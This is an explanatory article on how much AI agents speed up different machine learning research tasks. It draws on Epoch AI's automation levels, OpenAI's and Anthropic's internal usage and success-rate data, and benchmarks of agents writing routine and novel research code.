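# Which machine learning research tasks AI assistance speeds up most and least

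## The tasks of machine learning research and how a speedup is measured

Machine learning research is the study of how computer programs can learn from data. In practice, it consists mostly of building models, training them and comparing the results. Many researchers now do part of this work with AI systems, mainly coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files, run commands and act on the results over many steps. An agent may save hours on one task and no time on another. Comparing tasks requires a list of them and a measure of time that applies to them all.

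### One small project, from question to paper

In an invented example, a researcher suspects that a small language model learns arithmetic better when its training data contains no near-duplicate documents. She searches the literature and finds a paper with a similar claim, so she first tries to reproduce its published result. The paper's code depends on an old version of a library, so she has to migrate the code to the current one. Then she decides which models to compare and how large a difference would convince her. These decisions take research judgement, often called taste, which is skill in choosing questions and experiments, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to stop.

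Next she writes a filter that removes duplicates from the dataset, a configuration file, and some glue code, which connects existing components (a data loader, a model, a logging tool) without adding a new method. Training is too slow, so she rewrites a kernel, a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. She launches a training run, the process that fits a model to data, and then a sweep, a set of runs that differ only in chosen settings. One run crashes overnight and she restarts it. The results look good, but then she notices that her filter also removed the hardest problems from the test set. This is a silent error, one where the code finishes normally but gives a wrong result. She fixes the filter, repeats the runs, finds a smaller effect, decides that it is real and writes the paper.

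If the researcher's kernel halves training time, the program has a twofold speedup. The speedup of her work in writing the kernel is a separate measure. It is the human time a task takes without AI divided by the human time it takes with AI, where the time with AI includes instructing it and checking its output.

### Epoch AI's task list

The most detailed public list of machine learning research tasks is in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. O\*NET is the database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher's job begins with analysing problems that involve "computer hardware and software", which could describe almost all of a researcher's work. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore used a literature review and brainstorming to draw up a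 more detailed list for frontier AI companies.

It has six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the company's own use of agents by this list, glosses them in a line each:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
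- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

The phases are divided into subcategories, which contain more than sixty tasks. "Run", for instance, has three subcategories: monitoring and repairing runs in progress, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping publicly deployed models stable. Tasks are split further where it seemed plausible that AI would automate their parts at very different times. Tasks that call for taste are also split more finely, because people disagree about them.

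Each task carries an automation level from 0 to 5. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | A team decides in a meeting which of two projects to drop |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, for lookups or polishing | A researcher asks a chatbot for the name of a plotting option |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task; the human mostly drives and reviews everything | An AI suggests lines of a data loader, and the researcher reads each one |
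| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction; the human makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent writes a filter and an evaluation script, and the researcher decides how they fit together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; the human supervises, corrects and approves | An agent sets up a sweep, launches it and tabulates the results, and the researcher approves the table |
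| 5 | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent restarts crashed runs all night while everyone sleeps |

The three writers assigned the levels themselves and call the exercise "quite subjective". In the newsletter version, Epoch AI adds that such posts represent only their writers' views. A 4 on this list is therefore the three writers' informed opinion in June 2026, and no one timed the tasks to arrive at it.

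### Where researchers' time goes

A large speedup on a task that takes ten minutes a month saves little time, so the time each task takes matters as much as the speedup. The best description of how long these tasks take predates the current agents. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from industry, nonprofits and universities open-ended questions. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these were quick compared with implementing the ideas. All eight said that engineering and debugging can take a great deal of time, and this remained a core part of their work even as they became more senior.

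The interviews rank the tasks but don't give reliable percentages. Owen notes that planning time is hard to estimate because planning overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work. The researchers' estimates also differed a lot. Owen asked them to imagine an AI that could replace a model's attention mechanism with a sparser variant, then retrain and evaluate the model. One said it would automate 60% of their time, while another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

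Even if AI removes 60% of a person's hours completely, the remaining 40% still takes as long as before, so the whole job goes at most 2.5 times faster. The remaining tasks then fill nearly all of the working day. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take a larger share of researchers' effort as automation advances. A 2024 account of how researchers spend their time is therefore probably out of date for heavy users of agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track how researchers allocate their time, and this data would help a good deal.

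### Success rates, code shares, levels and hours

People cite at least four kinds of numbers as evidence that AI speeds up research. Each kind measures something different, and converting one into another requires additional information.

A success rate is the share of attempts that end in an acceptable result. It does not count the human effort behind each attempt. The best-known measure built on success rates is the 50% time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that this does not mean every shorter task should be delegated. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Human interventions,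 the points at which a person corrects, redirects or takes over from an agent, also matter. A model that needs half as many will probably fail in more complex ways, so each one takes more labour. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved at least one intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot be used to determine how much AI speeds up AI development.

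A share of code is easier to count and harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* has the best-known figure in its headline. A model could write 80% of the lines while people spend just as long as before reading them. The total amount of code changes as well. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what that implies for a researcher's total output. His model, which METR (2026) published in July, divides research into coding and everything else:

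$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $U$ is the overall gain, $\beta$ is the share of time that went into coding before AI, $g$ is the speedup on coding, and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the formula reduces to $g^{\beta}$, and code output rises by exactly $g$. In that case, to take two illustrative shares, eight times the code means an overall gain of about 2.8x if coding took half the time and about 1.7x if it took a quarter. The model assumes that researchers divide their time optimally, which they may not. Kwa presents its assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with them.

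An automation level describes who leads the work, so AI can save very different amounts of time on two tasks at level 4. Approving a table of results may take a minute, while approving a change to shared training code may take an afternoon. Company-wide indices have the same limitation, including the one based on Epoch AI's scale that Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* describes.

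Hours saved comes closest to measuring how much AI speeds up the work. It is also the hardest measure to get, because it depends on how long the same task would have taken without AI, which nobody observes when they do the task with AI.

### Counting the minutes

The human time that a task takes with AI has four parts:

$$\text{net time} = \text{instructing} + \text{steering} + \text{checking} + (\text{chance of failure} \times \text{time to redo by hand})$$

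The speedup of the work is the time it takes by hand divided by the net time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task takes 240 minutes by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends 15 minutes instructing it, 15 steering it and 30 checking the result. One attempt in five fails and she has to do the whole task herself, which adds an average of 0.2 × 240 = 48 minutes.

| Invented case | Instructing and steering | Checking | Expected redoing | Net time | Speedup |
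|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 min | 30 min | 48 min | 108 min | 2.2x |
| Agent never fails | 30 min | 30 min | 0 min | 60 min | 4.0x |
| Agent fails half the time | 30 min | 30 min | 120 min | 180 min | 1.3x |
| Checking takes three hours | 30 min | 180 min | 48 min | 258 min | 0.93x |

The agent has the same 80% success rate in the first and last cases, but in the last it slows the researcher down slightly. If checking takes 30 minutes, the agent could fail up to three times in four before working by hand would be faster. If it fails 20% of the time, it stops saving time once checking takes more than 162 minutes. The time a person needs to check the output can therefore determine whether the agent speeds up the work, even when the AI itself stays the same.

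The formula assumes that checking catches every failure, so it can overstate the speedup from AI by leaving out the time lost later to undetected errors, possibly weeks. It can also slightly understate the speedup, because a failed attempt sometimes produces useful pieces. Time spent waiting for the agent belongs in the total if the researcher sits and watches it. If she works on something else, most of that time doesn't count, though switching back and forth takes some time too.

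### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster, whereas the comparisons so far have kept the task the same. METR (2026), in a note on this substitution, separates three measures of productivity gain, or "uplift". Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person can do the work of a typical pre-AI day with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work of a typical day with AI would take without it. Uplift in value compares the value of what the person produces with and without AI.

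In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), each of which takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. Without AI, the engineer completes four of each. The same work takes six hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The engineer then uses the spare time to write more pull requests, finishing the day with eight pull requests and four documents. That work would take twelve hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. The increase in the value of the engineer's work lies somewhere between these two figures. If value equals the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by about 41%.

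Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, state the first two measures in general form. Write $t^0_j$ and $t^1_j$ for the time that task $j$ takes before and after AI, and $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ for how often the person does it:

$$\text{old} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad\qquad \text{new} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

The two measures differ only in whose task list supplies the weights. Uplift in value provably lies between them if the person allocates time optimally and doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. This ordering can fail if people misjudge where AI helps them.

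The gap between the measures grows with the speedup. If pull requests in METR's example become five times faster (one hour instead of five) rather than twice as fast, the three figures become +67% on old tasks, +124% in value and +200% on new tasks. The extreme case is what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two authors began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app took minutes instead of months, but he had built essentially none before, which is evidence that they were worth little to him relative to the time they would have taken. In a research group, the equivalent might be a polished dashboard for an experiment that nobody will look at again.

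This matters for any speedup measured on tasks people chose to give to an AI. METR applies the point to an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who found that using Claude cuts the time for a task by 80% and derived a gain of about 17% across the economy. The 80% comes from particular requests. A translator may finish one paragraph five times faster without speeding up the rest of their translation work as much.

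### Why people misjudge their own speedup

The easiest way to measure a speedup is to ask people, but they can report a speedup when AI actually slowed them down. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list real tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") recounts that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

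The interval around that 19% is wide, from 2% to 39%, and the developers used early 2025 tools on ordinary software, so the result is poor evidence of how much agents speed up machine learning research now. METR's February 2026 update on a second trial, with 57 developers, found that tasks took 18% less time among developers who returned from the first trial (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Randomisation cannot correct for these missing tasks. One participant, for example, avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

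Surveys have the opposite problem of including everyone's guesses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey on AI use provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. In November, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two figures measure different things, so self-deception cannot explain the whole gap. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR nonetheless treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and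 one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

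## Which tasks OpenAI and Anthropic hand to AI agents

Records of what agents did avoid some of the problems with asking people how much AI has sped them up. When a researcher gives an agent a task, the session log records the request, the agent's steps and often the outcome, so this information doesn't depend on the researcher's memory. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used work records to describe AI's part in their research. OpenAI measured how much its agents write for each kind of task and how often they succeed. Anthropic estimated how much of its research work is now led by Claude, its family of models.

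### What OpenAI's agents write

In September 2026, OpenAI sorted the tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) from its researchers' coding agents by Epoch AI's six phases. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in monitoring training runs and in technical help, which researchers now seek less often from colleagues. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

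OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Some of the emphasis on code therefore probably comes from people whose main job is infrastructure.

The tiny share for planning is weak evidence that people rarely give planning to agents, because plans are short and could use few tokens even if agents did most of the planning. An agent can recommend dropping one of two projects in a paragraph, while implementing the other may take thousands of lines of code. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 also described planning as quick compared with implementation. OpenAI's report that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence that agents don't do most of the planning there.

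Token counts can also exaggerate an agent's contribution. An agent that monitors a training run overnight generates tokens whether or not anything goes wrong. If nothing does, those tokens may only replace two quick looks at a graph by a researcher.

### Success and intervention by length of task

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose across these groups from January to July, although agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, so a task counted as a success may have needed a researcher to step in, possibly more than once.

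In November, OpenAI published estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate nearly tripled on the longer tasks and doubled on the shorter ones, but the longer tasks started from a lower rate, so the gains in percentage points were almost the same (22 and 23). In October, agents still failed to finish about two-thirds of the longer tasks without help.

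The September analysis excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents attempted 100 tasks, of which 35 clearly succeeded, 35 clearly failed and 30 had an uncertain outcome, the calculated success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The range is probably wider for proposing experiments, whose quality may stay unclear for months, than for restarting crashed runs, where success is easy to verify.

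OpenAI also left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users. This makes the trends less noisy, but it can remove rare tasks and tasks that only a few specialists do.

### Success by kind of task

The November figures are more useful for comparing tasks because they also include success rates by kind of work. OpenAI reports rates for monitoring runs, launching runs and writing inference code (software that runs a trained model). The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own") adds rates for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) gives the broader categories, which cover August to October.

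| Kind of work | Agents succeed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

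Success rates for monitoring and launching training runs differ by 44 percentage points, so an average for the whole "run" phase would be of little use for deciding which of the two to delegate.

Code is also lower in the table than its share of tokens might suggest. Researchers evidently give agents a lot of coding that the agents often can't finish alone. This can still make sense, since a person may be able to fix a nearly correct program much faster than they could write it. Failed attempts also use tokens, so a task can have a high token count and a low success rate.

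The formula for net time gives a rough idea of what these rates could mean for a researcher. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work take 40 minutes, and the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch. The net time is then 78 minutes with a 79% success rate, a speedup of 2.3x, and 175 minutes with a 25% success rate, a speedup of 1.03x.

Assuming that people redo every failed attempt from scratch is too pessimistic for many tasks. If a ten-minute correction rescues half of the failures at the 25% success rate, the speedup rises to about 1.6x. The time saved on inference code therefore depends heavily on how easily people can fix failed attempts. It also depends on how long checking takes, which is the same at every success rate in this example.

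TechRadar notes that apparently finished work can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses such a mistake, it counts the task as a success, and a researcher has to correct the work later.

### Better agents or easier tasks?

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Such a change could raise the success rate even if the agents did not improve. For example, at the rates in the table, the average would be 52% if half of the delegated tasks were monitoring and half were inference code. It would rise to 65.5% if three quarters were monitoring and one quarter were inference code.

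This is a realistic concern because the token records show that monitoring and technical help, the two types of task on which agents succeed most often, grew notably between January and August. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because researchers can replace a three-hour task with an easier one of the same length.

Better agents may also have caused the shift. Researchers who find that an agent can watch a run reliably will give it more runs to watch. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could test old and new models on the same fixed set of tasks, or report success over time within each narrow kind of work. For now, the rise from 23% to 46% is weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving than the gap between 79% and 25% is about how tasks differ.

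That gap describes only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. The true gap would be larger if they give agents all kinds of routine monitoring but only the simplest inference code. It would be smaller if they give agents inference problems that a person has already failed to solve.

### How Anthropic builds its R&D Automation Index

Anthropic started from the work itself, including work that people did without much help. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes to track how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The R&D Automation Index is a prototype for the first of these. Its construction has several steps:

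1. Anthropic examines internal work records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) reports that these include other documentation as well as messages from Slack, a workplace chat service.
2. It takes a sample. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, the researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July 2026.
3. An agent based on Claude catalogues the sampled work, which came to about 15,000 tasks.
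4. Anthropic places the work on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels.
5. It calculates what share of the work falls at each level. Anthropic describes level 4 as work that Claude "leads".

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the measured areas had reached level 5, which Mint describes as covering everything from finding a problem to deploying the solution.

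At least 64% of the work was at level 3, after subtracting the 26% from the total at level 3 or above. Humans still closely directed most of the work at Anthropic in August, which is easy to miss because the headline figure is the share that Claude leads.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large, but it may partly reflect where the boundary between levels 3 and 4 falls. For example, a researcher might have to give an agent four rounds of close direction on each of ten similar tasks, while a somewhat better model needs only one request and a final check. All ten tasks would then move from level 3 to level 4, even if the researcher saved only a few minutes on each.

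### Which tasks enter the count

The index will also overstate how much of the current work AI does if people move to new tasks that AI does badly and an old task list leaves those tasks out. Anthropic checked for this by comparing the tasks with its list from January 2026. TecnoAndroid reports that the comparison found no increase in entirely new tasks done by people.

New tasks done by agents could still inflate the share. Suppose a group has 100 tasks and Claude leads 10 of them. Because agents are cheap to use, the group adds 20 small analyses that nobody would have done before, and Claude leads them all. Its share rises from 10% to 25%, even though people do as much of the original work as before. Weighting each task by the time it would have taken people before AI would reduce this effect, but would require estimating those times.

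Work records may also capture Claude's contribution better than a person's. An agent's work produces requests, files and messages, but a researcher can reject a bad idea without leaving any record for a classifier to read. Decisions about what not to do are therefore easy to undercount, and people probably still make most of them.

By Anthropic's figures, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, but about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research and development. The AI-driven share of computing power was therefore about twice as high for safety work as for the company's AI research and development overall.

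This doesn't mean AI saves safety researchers twice as much time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the estimates conservative and compute an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. The data also cover only one week, so they could depend a good deal on which experiments were running.

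The 26% at Anthropic and the 46% at OpenAI measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the two companies. OpenAI's figure is the agents' success rate on tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic's is the share of research work that AI leads. A company whose researchers delegated almost nothing could have a very high success rate on delegated tasks and a very low share of AI-led work.

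### Agent hours and human hours

Neither company's figures measure how much human time agents save on a task. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much scientific output. The total includes time wasted, such as when an agent spends all night on a bad fix. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so agents may be only part of the reason.

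Spending has the same weakness, because a dollar of tokens can buy either an important bug fix or a fifth version of a plot. At the list prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median researcher's daily use rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The heaviest tenth of users went from more than $7,000 to at least $23,000. Researchers clearly find more uses for agents when they can run several at once.

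OpenAI came closer to measuring value by asking researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, the headcount answer would imply that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If output grew only with the square root of headcount, the figure would be about 1.3 times. Both questions were hypothetical and covered all of a team's tasks together.

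Anthropic has more direct evidence of where human time goes once agents do much of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole company and finds that by August, the agents that employees use interactively were working six hours for every employee hour. It identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

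Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* (2026) reports that agents spend about 80% of session time waiting for people. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The time people spend on these sessions counts towards the net time their tasks take.

### Checks on the companies' figures

Both companies used AI to measure themselves. A model that misinterprets a task may repeat the error when judging the result. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies. Human reviewers could check for such errors by rating a random sample without seeing the AI's ratings. The sample would need to include difficult tasks, since agreement on thousands of easy ones could hide many mistakes on the few that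 matter most.

Anthropic gave METR extensive access to non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it.

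In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

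## Routine research code: boilerplate, configuration and glue

Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in OpenAI's token records in January. It includes both code that closely resembles what thousands of projects already contain and code for methods that nobody has implemented before. The familiar code is boilerplate, configuration or glue code. Boilerplate is nearly the same in every project, such as the loop that reads a batch of data, updates the model and records the error. Configuration sets the choices for a run, such as the dataset, model size and number of training steps, usually in a short text file. Glue code connects existing components.

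### Four files for one experiment

Suppose the researcher who removed near-duplicates from her training data wants to repeat the experiment on a new dataset of word problems. She needs a data loader, a configuration file, a launch script and a plotting script.

A data loader is mostly glue code. An agent opens a few records, works out which fields hold the question and the answer, and writes code that turns them into batches for the model. It can then run the loader and print a batch to check that it works. The researcher has to supply what the data doesn't show, such as that her group always holds out the same 2,000 problems for testing, or that she distrusts one of two answer fields that might have similar names.

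The agent copies the configuration file from the last experiment and changes the dataset and the name of the run. This takes seconds, but it can spoil the intended comparison. If the old file sets three passes through the data, the model trained on the filtered dataset gets less training than the one trained on the unfiltered dataset, because the filtered dataset is smaller. Any difference between the two models could then come from the amount of training. Setting an equal number of training steps avoids this, but the model then sees each remaining problem more often. Both configuration files are valid, and only the researcher knows which comparison she wants.

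The launch script requests GPUs, sets up the software and starts the run. Most of it is boilerplate, but some details are local, such as which queue to use, where the group keeps its saved models and which budget to charge. An agent can often find these in older scripts, if those are still correct.

The plotting script reads the logs and draws the curves. It is the easiest of the four to check, because the researcher can look at the plot. She still has to decide what goes on the horizontal axis, which baseline to show and whether to average over repeated runs.

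### Project conventions

The researcher could include all these details in her request, but writing it would then take longer. If she leaves them out, the agent has to find them in the project. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this, using 75 requests from researchers' real sessions with agents. Each project's files were restored to their state when the request was made, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. Seven models received each request with a summary of earlier decisions that still applied. An AI judge then marked the results against a hidden checklist of about 16 items per task.

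Three of the models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3) each passed about 69% of tasks when the checklist covered only the requested deliverables and general good practice. Adding requirements from earlier decisions or the project's files cut this to 40%, 32% and 28% respectively. In one case, an agent adapted a document-retrieval system but kept the search indexes for all datasets in one shared directory, although the project required a separate index for each. This kind of error can go unnoticed until the program runs on a second dataset.

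Some of the drop is inevitable, since a longer checklist gives models more ways to fail. But the three models were within half a percentage point of each other on the shorter checklist and almost 12 points apart on the longer one. Models that otherwise look equally good therefore seem to differ in how well they follow a project's conventions.

GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model, passed every item on 66% of tasks, and 62% of its failed runs missed only one or two items. A researcher could probably correct most of these errors quickly once she had found them.

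Lin and colleagues also report results by research stage. "Data and environment" covers work such as installing software, fetching data and converting formats. Agents passed this stage much more often than the code stage, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a task passes a stage only if it passes every item in it, and the tasks had far fewer items for data and environment. The last column of the table estimates the pass rate per item from each result, assuming that items fail independently, which is only roughly true.

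| Stage | Tasks that pass the whole stage (mean of seven models) | Items per task | Implied pass rate per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and environment | 86% | 2.3 | 94% |
| Code | 71% | 6.8 | 95% |
| Design | 59% | 6.5 | 92% |
| Execution | 57% | 5.2 | 90% |

On this rough correction, the gap between setup work and code disappears. Code also stays slightly ahead of design and execution.

### Session success at Anthropic

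Anthropic has measured how often its coding agent, Claude Code, succeeds in sessions with its own employees. It sorts tasks into four tiers: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. A Claude model judges a session successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on them reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies about 26% in late 2025. Anthropic graphs the rates for the three easier tiers but doesn't give the figures in its text. Because no rate can exceed 100%, routine tasks were at most 24 points ahead of open-ended ones in May. The gap was wider in late 2025 if agents already succeeded at more than half of routine tasks then, which seems likely.

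As at OpenAI, an unnoticed mistake can count as a success, such as when a researcher accepts a faulty plotting script without reading it. Anthropic also cautions that changes in workload can affect the rates in the short term.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative because it cannot trace all of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes automatically generated files that no person wrote. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Launch and plotting scripts often count only toward this higher figure, because many researchers never merge them.

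Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The warning matters most for boilerplate, which is long and easy to produce. If an agent writes a 300-line data loader where a person would have written 60 lines, the line count and Claude's share of it both go up, but the experiment is no further along. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the following spring, although they did not all agree.

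### Code for new methods

An open-ended task can still be easy to check. In an example from Anthropic, a software upgrade crashed training jobs, and Claude could confirm its fix by seeing whether the crash went away. Code for a new method often can't be checked this way, because nobody yet knows what result the correct version should produce.

ResearchCodeBench (2025) has 212 tasks in which a model must implement a new machine learning method. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), the best model succeeded on 37.3% of them. Of the errors, 58.6% were semantic, meaning the code ran but implemented the wrong algorithm or behaviour. If this share also held for the best model, with one error per failed task, about 37% of its attempts ran but were wrong, roughly as many as succeeded. The survey gives a similar best score, 39%, for SciReplicate-Bench, which has 100 tasks from 36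 papers on language processing.

In one ARE-bench repair task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made a semantic error. The project used KPConv, an operation on 3D points that combines information from each point's neighbourhood. The model wrote a module named KPConv that processed every point separately. Because the name was right and the code ran, someone skimming the file could easily have missed the error.

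Papers make this kind of mistake more likely. *AI for Auto-Research* points out that they mix equations, pseudocode and prose, and leave important implementation choices implicit. The agent can fill such gaps in a data loader with whatever most projects do, but in a new method the usual choice may be the one the researchers wanted to change.

AI agents still struggle to extend research code even when they are given an existing codebase and expert instructions. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on implementing new extensions of 12 research papers, starting from each paper's codebase, and ran the resulting code to check whether it met fixed criteria. The best agent succeeded about 33% of the time. Additional hints written by people raised the best result, but it stayed below 44%. In an earlier version of *RExBench*, with nine agents, the best result with hints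 was below 40%. That difference is too small to show progress, since each of the 12 extensions is worth about eight percentage points.

### The gap between routine and new code

*AI for Auto-Research* contrasts these scores with those on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing reported bugs in real software, where the best systems scored above 76%. The roughly twofold gap is weak evidence that new research code is harder for AI than ordinary software, because models may have seen some of the SWE-bench problems during training. On a harder version, SWE-bench Pro, scores fell to 23%, below the best result on ResearchCodeBench.

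The clearest sign that agents have improved at implementing new methods comes from PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades code written from a research paper without running it. *ReproAgent* (2026) lists a mean score of 19.8 for a basic agent from 2025 and 73.7 for its own system. The newer system used both a newer Claude model and a more elaborate procedure, so the gain has at least two causes. Qwen's developers have since reported 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, a Chinese model.

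Lin and colleagues cite that 93.0% as an example of a score that leaves a lot untested, because the graders don't check whether the code runs or reproduces the paper's results. The same model, Qwen3.8-Max, completed only 38% of ARE-bench tasks in full. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because Code-Dev gives partial credit. With partial credit, the model scored 85% on ARE-bench.

The gap has therefore probably narrowed for methods that a paper already describes in detail. There is much less evidence for methods that a researcher is still working out. RExBench comes closest to that situation, but it appeared before the strongest models in ARE-bench were available. A good test would give the same models both routine and new tasks, and repeat this as new models come out. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) could supply the new tasks. It gives an agent a paper's released code with the main contribution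 deleted, and the agent has to rebuild the missing part to the standard of the original code. But the tasks span 13 areas of computer science, so only some concern machine learning.

### Time saved

Success rates are a poor guide to how much time AI saves on a data loader or a plot. Timed trials of software developers give a rough idea, since developers also write a lot of boilerplate and glue code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, as well as METR's 2025 trial, which found a slowdown. These results vary too much, and the developers' work is too different, to use any of them as the figure for machine learning researchers.

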